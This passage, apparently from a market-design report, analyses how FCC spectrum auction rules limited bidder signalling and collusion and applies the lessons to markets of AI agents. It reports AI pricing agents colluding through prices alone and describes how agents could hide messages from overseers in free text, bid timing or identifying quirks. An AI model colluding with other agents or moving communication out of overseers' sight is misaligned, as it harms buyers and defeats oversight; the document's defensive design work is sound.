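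The FCC later relaxed the rule and let bidders choose among nine amounts in Auction 35 (2000–01) and in the 2006 sale known as AWS-1. The lowest was the minimum bid, and the others were 1.1 times that amount, 1.2 times and so on. In the 700 MHz auction of 2008, the FCC offered only three amounts for individual licences in one of the blocks.

Bidders had also used withdrawals to send messages. Cramton and Schwartz mention code bids that were placed and then withdrawn, and a friendlier tactic in which a bidder withdrew from a licence its rival wanted so that the rival would stop competing elsewhere. When the FCC proposed limiting withdrawals, AT&T argued that they were critical to a bidder's strategy. NextWave supported limits and suggested a final stage in which a bidder could not return to a market it had withdrawn from. The FCC told its staff to consider limiting the number of rounds in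 which bidders could withdraw, and in Auction 35 and AWS-1 it allowed withdrawals in two rounds.

Limiting bid withdrawals hurts honest bidders. If a firm wants two licences as a pair but is left with only one, it can withdraw its bid on that one, though it may have to pay a penalty.

### Measuring the room for messages

A message's capacity is measured in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit, and a choice among N options carries log₂ N bits. The table applies this formula to the choices a bidder can make.

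| What the bidder chooses | Options | Bits | Most the message can add to the bidder's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three free digits | 1,000 | 10.0 | $999 |
| One of nine amounts | 9 | 3.2 | 80% of the minimum bid |
| One of three amounts, equally spaced | 3 | 1.6 | 20% of the minimum bid |
| A single posted price | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Which of 1,479 licences to bid on | 1,479 | 10.5 | The full price of an unwanted licence |

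The bidder pays these costs only if its bid wins. For USWest, $999 is about 0.3 per cent of its bid. Under the later rules, with a 5 per cent increment, USWest would have had to choose among nine amounts from about $301,000 to $542,000. It would have needed three bids to name one of 493 markets, or six if only three amounts were allowed. By then McLeod would probably have outbid USWest or let it have the licence.

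As the last row shows, click-box bidding still lets bidders signal through their choice of licence. A bidder that may bid on all 1,479 licences can send as much information by picking one as by freely choosing the last three digits of a bid. But to signal this way, it must make a real offer to buy the licence it picks. Suppose Waterloo was worth $200,000 to USWest, and there was a one in ten chance that McLeod would not bid again. The $313,378 bid would then have cost USWest about $11,000 on average, while signalling through the last three digits alone could have cost at most $100 on average.

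Click-box bidding removed messages that cost almost nothing to send, but a bidder could still send one by bidding on a rival's license and risking having to buy it. In the AWS-1 auction, T-Mobile became the standing high bidder for Hawaii in round 55, and Cavalier Wireless later outbid it. In round 117 T-Mobile bid to retake Hawaii and also bid, for the only time in the auction, on Columbia, Missouri, which Cavalier had held since round 62. Cavalier retook Columbia in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again. Bajari and Yeo present this as anecdotal evidence of retaliation, but it shows that a bidder could link the contests for two licenses using only the amounts on the menu.

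### What a bidder could enter in Auction 113

Auction 113 sold 200 licences between 2 and 23 June 2026. It was a clock auction with one licence in each category, so a bidder's demand for any licence was either one or zero. The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses* (2025) sets out the rules. Before every round after the first, the system announced a start-of-round price and a higher clock price for each licence. The gap was initially 10 per cent, and the FCC could vary it between 5 and 30 per cent.

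| Situation | What the bidder could enter | Price attached |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 (wants the licence) | The minimum opening bid |
| Later, already in the bidding for the licence | 1 (stays in) | The clock price |
| Later, already in | 0 (leaves) | Any permitted price from the start-of-round price to the clock price |
| Later, not in | 1 (comes in) | The same range, but it affects only the order of processing |
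| Staying in, or bidding in round 1 | An instruction to leave later | Any permitted price above the current clock price |

Bidders could name prices for leaving or entering only in multiples of $10 below $10,000, $100 from $10,000 to $100,000, and $1,000 above $100,000. The FCC chose these multiples to deter bidders from using the last digits of a price to signal. Bidders could not withdraw a bid or add a comment.

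Bidders also couldn't leave a licence that nobody else wanted. This rule makes retaliation riskier but does not prevent it. Suppose a rival is the only bidder on a licence at $200,000, and a punisher bids on it too. If the rival stays, the price rises to $220,000. The punisher can then ask to leave, and if the rival stays again, the rival has to pay $20,000 more. But if both ask to leave at $220,000, the system randomly chooses which of them must keep the licence.

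The rules also leave bidders some room to signal with numbers through the prices at which they leave. According to the FCC's *Auction 113 Technical Guide* (2025), when one or more bidders leave and only one remains, the highest price at which anyone left becomes the public posted price. On a licence at $200,000, with a clock price of $220,000, a bidder can choose among 21 exit prices, which can carry 4.4 bits. On a licence at $10 million, there are 1,001 exit prices, which can carry 10 bits, the same as three free digits. This is a practical concern because the licences sold for about $18 million on average, by the totals in the FCC's *Auction 113*. The FCC's concealment of bidders' names would have made such a signal harder to interpret. A designer can remove most of this room for signalling by rounding exit prices in proportion to the licence's price. Allowing eleven evenly spaced exit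 prices in every round would limit the signal to 3.5 bits on any licence.

### The cost of coarse increments

The simplest rule would allow bidders to leave only at whole steps of the clock. An example in the FCC's guide shows the drawback of this rule. The start-of-round price is $200,000 and the clock price is $220,000. Bidder 1 will pay up to $202,000 and Bidder 2 up to $218,000.

If bidders can name a price between $200,000 and $220,000, Bidder 1 leaves at $202,000 and Bidder 2 wins at that price. If they can bid only in whole steps, neither accepts $220,000, and the system picks a winner at random at $200,000. Half the time the licence goes to Bidder 1, who values it $16,000 less than Bidder 2 does, so the average loss of value is $8,000. The seller also receives $2,000 less. The FCC adds that allowing prices between steps lets it use larger increments, which shortens the auction.

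How much coarse steps cost in general depends on how often two bidders' values fall within the same step. Suppose one licence is for sale to two bidders, each equally likely to value it at any amount from $0 to $100. The price rises in equal steps, and if both bidders drop out at the same step, the winner is random. With n price levels, they drop out together with probability 1/n. In those cases their values differ by a third of a step on average, and the wrong bidder wins half the time. The average loss in dollars is therefore

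loss = 1/n × 100/n × 1/3 × 1/2 = 100 ÷ (6n²)

| Price levels | Bits in the price at which a bidder leaves | Average value lost | Share of the best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | $0.002 | Under 0.01% |
| 10 | 3.3 | $0.17 | 0.25% |
| 5 | 2.3 | $0.67 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.6 | $1.85 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 1.0 | $4.17 | 6.3% |

Cutting the number of price levels from 100 to ten removes half the bits and barely worsens the auction's result. Below five levels, removing each further bit does much more harm. These figures assume that bidders' values are spread widely. If all the bidders value a licence at between $90 and $100, ten levels from $0 to $100 can't separate them, and the auction is no better than a lottery. The designer should therefore compare the step size with the likely differences between bidders' values, not with the price.

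### Rounds and batches

Bidders can also signal to rivals through the timing of their bids. Auction 113's round structure prevented most of this. A bidder could change its bids as often as it liked during a round, but only the last version counted and rivals saw none of the changes. The system then processed all requests to leave or enter in an order set by how far each price lay between the start-of-round price and the clock price, with ties broken at random, so acting first gave no advantage.

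Bidders could not make much use of silence either, because the system treated a missing bid as a request to leave at the start-of-round price. A bidder also had to stay active on 95 per cent of its eligibility or lose some of it. Bidders could still choose in which round to make a move.

A market that runs continuously can get a similar effect by collecting offers for a fixed interval and clearing them together. If a market publishes each offer immediately with a millisecond time stamp, an agent with an hour to post an offer can choose among 3.6 million moments. That choice can carry 21.8 bits of information and costs the agent almost nothing. If the market instead clears once a minute, the agent can choose among only 60 batches, which reduces the information to 5.9 bits. This works only if the market publishes the offers in each batch in random order or sorted by price, because listing them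 in order of arrival would restore part of the channel.

Batching offers slows trade. An agent whose offer arrives at a random time waits half an interval on average, which is 30 seconds with one-minute batches and 30 minutes with hourly ones. A negotiation that needs ten exchanges takes about ten intervals. The delay hardly matters for a contract to supply office furniture next month, but it can rule out trade in computing capacity that a buyer needs within seconds. Auction 113 took 72 rounds over three weeks, which is acceptable for licences that last years.

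### Message formats for agents

Free text is by far the widest channel in a market of AI agents. A 200-character box that accepts only lower-case letters and spaces allows 27²⁰⁰ different messages, or about 950 bits. Language models can also convey information in ordinary text that an overseer doesn't notice. A designer should therefore limit how much agents can express in a bid, and not rely on reading what they write.

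The usual way to limit the information a bid can carry is to replace free text with fixed fields, such as a product code, a quantity, a price and a delivery date from a list. Each field still adds some capacity, so a choice among eight delivery dates adds 3 bits. Labels can also carry information. The FCC warned applicants in Auction 113 not to use company names or file names that refer to the licences on offer. In an agent market, the operator can assign the names and product codes, and can require round quantities as well as round prices.

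Fixed fields prevent trades that depend on terms the form doesn't cover. For example, a seller may be able to deliver half an order early, or a buyer may accept a substitute at a discount. If one trade in twenty needs such a term and would create $40 of value, the form costs $2 per trade on average. The operator can add a field for any term that comes up often. It can also open a text channel between a buyer and a seller after they agree on a price, though competing sellers could still use it to communicate if one of them posed as a buyer.

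Rounding prices requires more caution where sellers post prices than in auctions, because large price steps can keep prices high even as they stop sellers from putting messages in their prices. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $1, and buyers always choose the cheaper one. If prices must be multiples of 10 cents and both sellers charge $1.10, neither gains by undercutting, because the next price down leaves no profit. Buyers then pay 10 per cent above cost without any collusion. If prices could be set in whole cents, a seller could undercut $1.10 by a cent and take the whole market.

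Cancelled offers resemble the withdrawn bids of the early FCC auctions. An agent that can post an offer and cancel it before anyone accepts can show rivals a number without being held to it. The operator can let agents change or cancel offers until the batch closes, while the offers are still hidden from everyone else, and then make them binding for one interval. This lets an agent correct a mistake without signalling to rivals.

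Binding offers make sellers charge for the risk that their costs change. If a seller's cost is $80 and has a 10 per cent chance of jumping to $100 while the offer stands, its expected cost is $82, so it must ask at least that much to break even. It could ask $80 if it had the right to cancel. Shorter intervals reduce this premium, but they also give agents more moments to choose from. Allowing a small number of cancellations, as the FCC did in Auction 35, is a compromise for markets where costs change suddenly.

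### Coordination that needs no message

These rules work only against bidders that coordinate by communicating. No limit on the bid format would prevent demand reduction, because a bidder must be able to state how much it wants.

Learning agents can bid low without exchanging text, as those in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions did with only 19 permitted bids. Permitting fewer bids would not have stopped them from returning to low bids that had once been profitable.

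Sellers can also coordinate through prices alone, as Anthropic's agents did once they could read only the public listings. An operator could round the listed prices, but buyers need to see them, and a seller that sees a rival's price can match it.

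## Deciding what bidders learn during the auction

Under click-box bidding, bidders could still retaliate by choosing which licence to bid on. A retaliatory bid sends a message only if the target can tell who placed it, and the FCC used to publish every bid with the bidder's name after each round. In 2006 it proposed to hide the names until the auction closed, and it has since done so in many auctions.

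### How the FCC came to hide names

On 31 January 2006, the FCC proposed limiting what bidders could see during AWS-1, its sale of 1,122 mobile broadband licences. Bidders would see the highest bid on each licence and how many companies bid for it. They would not see who placed any bid, the amounts of losing bids, which licences each company had applied for or how large a deposit it had paid.

The Department of Justice supported the change in a submission on 3 March. It argued that companies can't reach a tacit agreement, or punish anyone for breaking one, without knowing who the other bidders are. Its new evidence came from Roanoke, Virginia, where a recent auction had offered three nearly identical blocks of spectrum. Three bidders affiliated with large carriers were each bidding unopposed on a different block when a smaller company joined in. One of the three fought the newcomer for a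 single block and paid nearly 25 per cent more than the other two paid for theirs. A bidder that cared only about price would have switched to one of the cheaper blocks.

The department called this bidding anomalous but did not claim to have proved collusion. A company may avoid a large rival because it has a tacit agreement, fears retaliation, or expects to lose to a richer bidder. In the 1996–97 auction, other companies had avoided whichever block AT&T was bidding on, even when the equivalent block cost as much as 50 per cent more. Bidders needed to know their rivals' names to avoid them, whatever the motive.

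Staff economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces competition law, supported the proposal with more reservations. The FTC's *Reply Comment of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (2006) points out that some collusive strategies work even when bidders don't know who placed each bid. In Brusco and Lopomo's model, for example, a bidder resumes competing fully as soon as anyone else bids on its object. The staff also noted that economic theory does not settle whether anonymity raises or lowers a seller's revenue.

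Several mobile companies objected. Cingular complained that the FCC had cited theory but no evidence that publishing names had ever caused collusion. The news agency Reuters, which reported the results of each round, accused the FCC of incurring "real costs in pursuit of phantom benefits", according to RCR Wireless News' *FCC wrestles with auction rules in advance of June 29 start date* (2006). The department replied that collusion through bids is hard to detect and prosecute, so the rules should reduce the opportunity for it.

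Cramton, now working for T-Mobile, argued that few bidders had retaliated in 1996–97 and that those who did had only sometimes succeeded. The department responded by citing Cramton's own study with Schwartz, which found that companies that signalled had paid much less than others.

T-Mobile and two smaller carriers also said that knowing rivals' names helps a bidder predict which technology its neighbours will use, and so how much interference to expect and which networks its customers could roam on. The department replied that the leading bidder in one round may not win, and that most companies would choose their technology only after the auction.

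### The test that AWS-1 narrowly passed

In April the FCC adopted a compromise. It would publish names only if the auction looked competitive enough to make collusion difficult. Cramton's record of advisory work, *Experience of Peter Cramton Advising Bidders in Spectrum Auctions*, includes developing this rule for T-Mobile. The notice in the Federal Register (2006) sets out the measure:

eligibility ratio = total eligibility of all bidders ÷ total size of all licences

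The FCC would publish bidders' names if the ratio of their combined eligibility to the total size of the licences was at least 3. It counted each bidder's eligibility only up to half the total size of the licences, so a few very large bidders could not raise the ratio to 3 on their own, and at least six bidders were needed. For example, if the licences add up to 100 units and four bidders have eligibility for 100, 100, 60 and 50, the ratio is 3.1 without the cap and 2 with it.

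The ratio for AWS-1 was 3.04. Electronic Design reported that on 28 July the FCC announced it would publish names after all, citing the $4.3 billion that bidders had paid in deposits. T-Mobile could apparently retaliate against Cavalier Wireless in that auction because the names were public. If the FCC had hidden them, T-Mobile would have known that someone had outbid it for Hawaii, but not that the same company held Columbia, Missouri.

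The narrow margin attracted suspicion. The campaign group Public Knowledge reported a study by the economist Gregory Rose, who found that four of the qualified bidders never bid and seven bid only once. Without those 11, the ratio would have been 2.89 and the FCC would have hidden the names. Rose had no proof that anyone had recruited them. The FCC rejected the idea that applicants had manipulated the test by choosing which faulty applications to correct. Its reason was that the ratio depended on deposits, and applicants had no similar chance to correct those.

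Even so, a bidder can cheaply influence a test based on refundable deposits. If $4.3 billion in deposits produced a ratio of 3.04, raising the ratio by 0.1 would have taken roughly $140 million more. Tying up that sum for two months at 5 per cent annual interest costs about $1.2 million, which is very little in an auction that raised $13.7 billion. In a market of AI agents, a test that counted participants would be even easier to influence, because one principal can create many agents.

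### Why the FCC dropped the test

In its 2007 order for the 700 MHz auction, the FCC decided to hide bidders' names no matter how competitive the auction looked. It reasoned that an established company acting alone can retaliate to keep a newcomer out, even when many others are bidding. It considered the danger greatest when several interchangeable blocks are for sale, prices are likely to be high and the result will shape the market afterwards. Verizon and Google supported the decision.

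MetroPCS, a smaller carrier, objected that it needed to know who else was interested in a market to judge how well it could stand out there. It said it might pay more for a licence if its future competitors had different business plans. It also argued that small companies use the names of other bidders to reassure their lenders that a licence is worth the price. Cramton, this time writing for AT&T, argued that anonymity would make the auction less efficient. A group of rural carriers warned that only large companies could afford to analyse the bids and work out who was behind them.

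The FCC replied that nobody yet knew which technologies would be used in the band, so the names would give limited help in valuing licences. It concluded that the risk of anticompetitive bidding outweighed the benefit. By then, bidders also had prices from a decade of earlier sales to guide them.

MetroPCS's point about future competitors has the most economic substance, because it concerns what a licence is worth to a bidder. Suppose a licence is worth $12 million to a company if its main competitor in the area will be a business carrier, and $8 million if it will be another discount carrier. If both are equally likely and the company can't find out which, it may stop at $10 million. It will then sometimes overpay and sometimes lose a licence it should have won.

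Whether anonymity helps or hurts small bidders is harder to tell. The Justice Department expected it to help them, since large companies could no longer single them out as in Roanoke. But in 2008 three companies bought 80 per cent of the spectrum, while the top four in the earlier AWS-1 auction bought 71 per cent. The two auctions sold different licences, so this doesn't show that anonymity helped the largest bidders.

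### Jump bids in four auctions

Bajari and Yeo compared four large auctions to see whether bids became less suspicious as the FCC tightened its rules. The table shows their counts alongside the rules in force. In the table, a jump bid is one more than 5 per cent above the minimum.

| | C block, 1995–96 | Auction 35, 2000–01 | AWS-1, 2006 | 700 MHz, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names published during the auction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
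| Amounts a bidder could choose | Any | 9 | 9 | 1 or 3 |
| Minimum opening bids as a share of final prices | None set | 2.6% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| Bids placed | 27,763 | 19,798 | 16,197 | 36,418 |
| Bids above the minimum | 48.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| Jump bids | 4.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Standing high bidders raising their own bids | 2.04% | 0.23% | 0.08% | 0.77% |

Most of the fall in bids above the minimum came before the FCC hid any names, and click-box bidding is the likely cause. Jump bids almost disappeared in 2008, but this can't be attributed to anonymity, because the FCC also cut the number of permitted amounts that year, and a bidder offered only one amount can't jump. The odd behavior in the last row, a company raising its own winning bid, became more common instead of less, and was about ten times as common in 2008 as in 2006.

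### Testing whether bids reflect stable values

Bajari and Yeo also tested whether each bidder's choices were consistent with fixed values for the licences. A bidder is straightforward if, in every round, it bids the minimum on whatever set of licences would give it the most profit at current prices. Suppose it chooses set S in round r and set T in round q. Let P with a subscript be the price of a set in that round. The first choice shows that S was worth at least as much extra as it cost over T in round r. The second shows that S was worth no more extra than it would have cost over T in round q. Putting the two together removes the unknown values:

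Pᵣ(S) − Pᵣ(T) ≤ P_q(S) − P_q(T)

The extra cost of S over T must be no higher in the round when the bidder chose S than in the round when it chose T.

Suppose a company bids on North in round 10, when North costs $100,000 and South costs $90,000. It must value North at least $10,000 more than South. In round 11, North costs $110,000 and South costs $120,000, and the company switches to South. It is now offering $10,000 more for the licence it values less, and no fixed pair of values can explain both choices. A retaliating bid on an unwanted licence can produce this pattern.

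For each round, Bajari and Yeo looked at the bidders that had changed their set of licences since the previous round and calculated the share that passed. In the C block auction the share was well below 100 per cent in almost every round before round 93. In the 700 MHz auction it was 100 per cent in most rounds after round 33. The other two auctions fell in between.

This trend is consistent with less collusion, but honest bidders can fail the test too. A company that runs out of money may switch to a worse licence, and one that is building a network may want North only if it can also have South. In the C block auction, bidders could bid on cheap licences they didn't want to keep their eligibility, a tactic called parking. Higher minimum opening bids made parking riskier in the later auctions. The test can also miss successful collusion, because a company that quietly keeps to its share of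 the licences never changes its set, so the test never counts it.

### Retaliation with and without names

Bajari and Yeo's search for retaliation in AWS-1 and the 700 MHz auction is the comparison that bears most directly on anonymity. They looked for cases in which a bidder had lost a licence to a rival in the previous two rounds and then bid on another licence that the rival clearly wanted and the bidder otherwise did not. They then added conditions to exclude doubtful cases. The last two columns divide their counts by the number of bids placed.

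| Conditions | AWS-1 (names shown) | 700 MHz (names hidden) | AWS-1, per 10,000 bids | 700 MHz, per 10,000 bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic conditions | 317 | 275 | 196 | 76 |
| Only one rival and one licence fit | 136 | 78 | 84 | 21 |
| Bidder did not give up while the rival continued | 103 | 67 | 64 | 18 |
| Bidder stopped when the rival stopped | 38 | 17 | 23 | 5 |

On the strictest count, apparent retaliation was five times as common per bid when the FCC published bidders' names, but only 2.2 times as common per licence offered (3.4 versus 1.5 per hundred licences).

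Bidders in 2008 could not see whom they were punishing, so some of the 17 cases that year may have been correct guesses, and others may have met the conditions by coincidence. Those coincidences suggest how many of the 38 AWS-1 cases were also coincidences, about 8 at the 2008 rate per bid or about 17 at the 2008 rate per licence. That would leave between 21 and 30 cases of real retaliation in AWS-1.

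Rose searched the same AWS-1 bids with a method based on Cramton and Schwartz's and found 31 suspicious bids. The FCC objected that Cramton and Schwartz had relied heavily on code bids, which bidders in AWS-1 could not place, and that Rose had not ruled out other explanations. It also noted that the 31 bids were less than 0.2 per cent of the total, but a few threats can discourage competition for many licences.

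Bidders had fewer amounts to choose from in 2008, but this matters less here than for jump bids, because these cases depend on which licence a company bid on. The 700 MHz auction also differed in having higher opening prices, different companies and some bidding on packages of licences. Bajari and Yeo acknowledge that bidders may also have found less obvious ways to collude. The comparison has only one auction on each side, so it supports hiding names but can't establish how much difference that made.

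### What Auction 113 published

The table shows how far the FCC now takes anonymity, based on the procedures it adopted for Auction 113, the clock auction of June 2026.

| Information | During the auction | After the close |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bidders wanting each licence | Public after each round | Public |
| Price reached, and clock price for the next round | Public after each round | Public |
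| Who placed each bid | Hidden | Public |
| Licences each company had applied to bid for | Hidden | Public |
| Each company's deposit and eligibility | Shown only to that company | Public |
| Instructions to bid automatically in later rounds | Shown only to that company | Still hidden |

The FCC hid which applicants had signed a statement accepting interference from federal users of one part of the spectrum, because a signature would have hinted at which licences a company wanted. It also hid each bidder's eligibility, which Alltel had asked it to publish in 2007. If rivals can see a company's eligibility fall by 12 units just as demand drops for a 12-unit licence, they can tell that the company has stopped bidding for that licence.

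A commenter named Ravnitzky argued that bidders in small markets could still infer one another's strategies from the demand figures, and proposed publishing the figures later in the auction or after it. Verizon replied that this would complicate bidding software and strategies. The FCC agreed with Verizon, and added that Ravnitzky had offered no evidence that its existing procedures had helped anyone collude.

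Ravnitzky was right that the figures can reveal what individual bidders are doing. If demand for one licence falls from two to one in the same round that demand for a neighbouring licence rises from one to two, the remaining bidder can guess where its rival went. But in this auction, delaying the figures would have hidden only the exact number of bidders for each licence. Each category contained one licence, and its price kept rising only while at least two bidders wanted it, so anyone watching the price could tell whether the licence was contested. The FCC could have hidden this only by hiding the prices, and nobody could have bid sensibly without them.

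### Delaying information in a market that never closes

The FCC can publish everything at the close because the licences are sold by then and the bidders may not meet again for years. A continuous market has no close, so its operator might publish the names after a delay instead. The repeated-game condition from the start shows how much this helps. If rivals can respond only after k periods, a deviator earns D for k periods and the competitive profit N from then on, instead of the collusive profit C throughout. With a discount factor of d, keeping to the arrangement pays if

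dᵏ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

With the same profits as in the earlier example, the right-hand side is 0.5.

| Periods before rivals can respond | Discount factor needed to sustain collusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.993 |

The required patience rises quickly, but agents that trade often can easily be that patient. At the discount factor of 0.9997 calculated earlier for sellers that reprice daily, collusion survives any delay of up to about 2,400 days, or six and a half years. The limit is the same for sellers that trade every minute, because shorter periods bring d closer to 1. A delay of a day or a week would break only an arrangement that was already close to collapse.

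Delay works better when sellers don't expect the arrangement to last. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each day that it will end because a principal replaces its agent or stops selling the product. Then d is about 0.95, and a two-week delay is enough to make deviating worthwhile.

But sellers may not need to wait for the announcement. In the two-seller test market of Calvano and colleagues, with 1,000 potential customers, each seller has about 405 buyers if both charge $1.81. If one cuts its price to $1.63, the other's sales fall to about 284. The seller that lost sales can tell immediately that something has changed, and because it has only one rival, it knows who is responsible.

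With more sellers, an operator can do better by never telling them who cut the price. If any of ten rivals could have done it and the injured seller punishes one at random, it has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the right one. If a deviation goes unpunished whenever the guess is wrong, the threshold for d under Keppo and colleagues' formula for imperfect detection is 0.91 instead of 0.5. Sellers with d at 0.9997 are still above it, so anonymity is not a guarantee either. But the formula doesn't account for the effect of wrong guesses on the sellers punished by mistake. Nine punishments in ten would fall on a seller that had kept to the arrangement, which would then have less reason to continue.

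Anonymity also gives little protection against collusion when companies can punish a rival without knowing who it is. In a spectrum auction, a company can target one rival by bidding up the licences that rival wants. Sellers of a standard product can respond to an anonymous price cut by cutting their own prices, which hurts every seller, including the one that cut first. This costs the punishers more than a targeted attack would, so they may be less willing to do it.

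### Showing prices and hiding identities

Banchio and Skrzypacz found that learning agents competed once they knew the lowest bid that would have won. This finding is compatible with the case for hiding information, because the feedback did not include the bidder's name. An agent needs the price to work out what a different bid would have earned, but to punish a particular rival, it also needs to know who placed the bid. An operator can therefore publish the winning price and keep the winner's name from other bidders.

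In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, Wang and Ye (2026) simulated two Q-learning sellers of an identical product when demand was equally likely to be high or low in each period. The seller with the lower price took the whole market. In one version, a third party told both sellers the state of demand before they set their prices. In the other, it told them nothing. In both versions, the sellers could see the previous period's prices.

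In theory, patient sellers should earn more when they know demand, because they can charge the monopoly price at each level of demand. Less patient sellers should earn less, because high demand tempts each of them to undercut the other. Wang and Ye ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and found the opposite. Patient agents earned more without the information, and impatient agents earned more with it. An operator that withheld demand figures to stop patient agents from colluding could therefore help them instead.

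Selective disclosure can be worse for buyers than either. Wang and Ye also tested a third party that always reported high demand truthfully but sometimes reported low demand as high. Sellers could earn more than with full information, because the false reports made them less sure that a boom was real and so less tempted to undercut each other. A platform that earns a commission on sales might be tempted to do the same. A fixed rule to publish the same demand figures to everyone, including buyers, would remove that discretion.

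These results come from one learning algorithm and two sellers, who can't be anonymous to each other. They also leave open whether rivals should see past prices, because hiding past prices from one of two LLM agents lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. If the operator can choose, a reasonable compromise is to publish the current best price and the average of recent sales, but not a history of each seller's prices. With ten sellers of equal size, a 20-cent cut by one moves the average by only 2 cents, but if there are only two sellers, each can work out the other's price from the average and its own.

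An operator can handle MetroPCS's objection in a similar way, by publishing the relevant fact without the name. If a buyer of computing capacity needs to know which chips a seller uses, the offer can state the type of chip. This hides the seller's identity only if several sellers use the same type.

### Recognising a rival by its behaviour

The rural carriers' warning that bidders could work out the hidden names applies even more to software, which can easily compare every offer in a market. Agents can also be easy to recognise. The Gemini and Claude sellers in Lee's experiments each had a fixed opening price, so a rival could have told them apart from a single offer. A rival would need longer to tell apart two companies that use the same model, but might still do so from differences in their costs, stock and working hours.

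How long a rival needs to identify a seller depends on whether it can link one offer to the next. Telling 16 sellers apart requires 4 bits of information, so if each offer reveals half a bit about who made it, eight offers from the same source are enough in principle. A permanent pseudonym such as "Seller 7" links a seller's offers, and once a rival has worked out who Seller 7 is, it can identify every later offer under that name. Auction 113 avoided the problem by publishing only totals for each licence, so nobody could follow one bidder from licence to licence.

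In a market where buyers choose between individual offers, the operator can't publish only totals, but it can change the pseudonyms. In this example it would have to change them before the eighth offer, and all at once, because if only one seller gets a new name, the others can see which name disappeared and which replaced it. A seller that wants its rivals to recognise it can still identify itself after the change. NorthCoast put "011" on its bids even though the FCC was already publishing its name, and an agent could mark its offers with a favourite quantity or delivery date. Limiting what an offer can contain therefore matters as much as hiding names.

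Frequent changes of name also make it harder for buyers to use reputation to avoid dishonest or careless sellers. The operator can keep each seller's full record under its real identity and attach a rating to whatever pseudonym the seller is using. An exact rating, such as 4.87 from 1,342 sales, would identify the seller as surely as a name. A broad band such as "95 to 99 per cent of orders delivered" reveals much less. If 16 sellers are spread evenly over four bands, the band reveals 2 of the 4 bits needed to identify a seller.

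Buyers lose money when they can see only a seller's band and not its exact record. Suppose half the sellers in a band fail to deliver 1 per cent of the time and half fail 5 per cent of the time, and each failure costs the buyer $100. A buyer who could see exact records would choose a reliable seller and lose an average of $1 per order, while one who sees only the band would lose $3. Good sellers also lose, because they can't charge more for being better than the rest of their band. The operator can recover part of the loss by making sellers post a deposit that compensates buyers for failed orders.

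After a deal is made, the buyer usually needs the seller's real name to arrange delivery or make a complaint. A seller could therefore place small orders to find out which rival is behind a low price. If the smallest order costs $5, identifying ten rivals costs at most $50, and the seller may be able to use or resell what it bought. A larger minimum order makes this more expensive but also shuts out small buyers. If the operator can deliver the goods and handle complaints itself, as it can with data or computing time, it doesn't need to reveal the name.

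## Rules on agreements and outside contact, and their penalties

In Auction 113 the FCC hid every bidder's name and left little room for messages in the bids, but two bidders could still have identified themselves and exchanged messages by phone. The prohibited-communications rule, 47 CFR 1.2105(c), forbids such calls, and a separate rule bans most agreements to bid together. The FCC can enforce both rules because it knows who its bidders are and holds their money. The operator of a market of AI agents may not know who its bidders are or hold their money.

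### Who may not talk, and for how long

The rule applied from the application deadline on 11 February 2026 until the winners' down payments were due on 13 July, a date set in the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). That is 152 days, but bidding took only three weeks. The FCC has enforced a similar rule after bidding ended. In 2024 it fined AMG Technology, a bidder in one of its subsidy auctions, for talking about its winning bids during that period.

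During this period an applicant could not tell another applicant the substance of anyone's bids or bidding strategy. It also could not tell AT&T, T-Mobile or Verizon, even if they had not applied, because the FCC classed them as nationwide providers. The term "applicant" covers the company named on the form, its officers and directors, everyone who controls it, and every holder of 10 per cent or more, including investment funds. A company that applies and then fails to pay its deposit remains an applicant until the period ends. The ban applies even between applicants that want licences at opposite ends of the country.

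The rule forbids disclosure "in any manner", which covers hints and public statements. An applicant is allowed to say that it has applied, but it may break the rule by telling a reporter or posting on social media that it plans to stop bidding, because its rivals can see this. A request to investors for more money can also break the rule if it reveals what the company is bidding. Applicants can still carry on ordinary business, since a conversation is forbidden only if it concerns the licences on sale and also touches on bids, strategy or the structure of the market after the auction.

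Anyone who makes or receives a forbidden communication must report it within five business days. The report goes privately to the head of the FCC's auctions division, because a public filing would spread the information further. Each applicant also certifies that it has obeyed the rule, though the FCC warns that this certification will not outweigh evidence of a breach. The applicant certifies under penalty of perjury that it has described every agreement about the licences, including unwritten ones. It also names every direct or indirect owner of 10 per cent or more, so the FCC can see when two bidders share owners.

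### DISH and its two partners

Before 2015, applicants could bid together if they disclosed the agreement. In the AWS-3 auction of 2014–15, the satellite television company DISH bid alongside Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, which Judge Pillard called "nascent companies" in a later appeal. DISH held an indirect 85 per cent stake in each. Northstar and SNR claimed a 25 per cent discount meant for very small businesses, worth about $3.3 billion in total. A bidder with this discount pays $75 million on a $100 million bid. It therefore beats a rival offering $90 million, and the government receives $15 million less than the rival would have paid. Other carriers also complained that the three companies had often bid on the same licence in the same round, which made demand look stronger than it was.

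In 2015 the FCC found that DISH in effect controlled Northstar and SNR, and refused them the discount. The two companies then defaulted on some of the licences they had won. A federal appeals court agreed in 2017 that DISH had control, but told the FCC to give the companies a chance to renegotiate their terms with DISH.

The FCC also banned most joint bidding in 2015. An applicant now certifies that it has no agreement about bids, bidding strategy or the market structure after the auction with any other applicant or with a nationwide provider. Smaller carriers may still form a joint venture if they bid only through it. Carriers may also keep agreements about roaming, buying phones, leasing spectrum or transferring licences that don't deal with bidding. The joint-venture exception lets small firms pool their money openly, but it can reduce competition. If three carriers want two licences and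 two of them bid jointly, only two bidders remain for the two licences.

More than ten years after the first sale, the FCC sold 200 licences in Auction 113, most of them the defaulted ones. The auction raised $3.57 billion from seven winners. EchoStar, DISH's parent company, had asked for a $3.3 billion reserve price on the whole sale, partly to protect the defaulting bidders from very large debts. The FCC refused because too high a reserve could have left the spectrum unsold.

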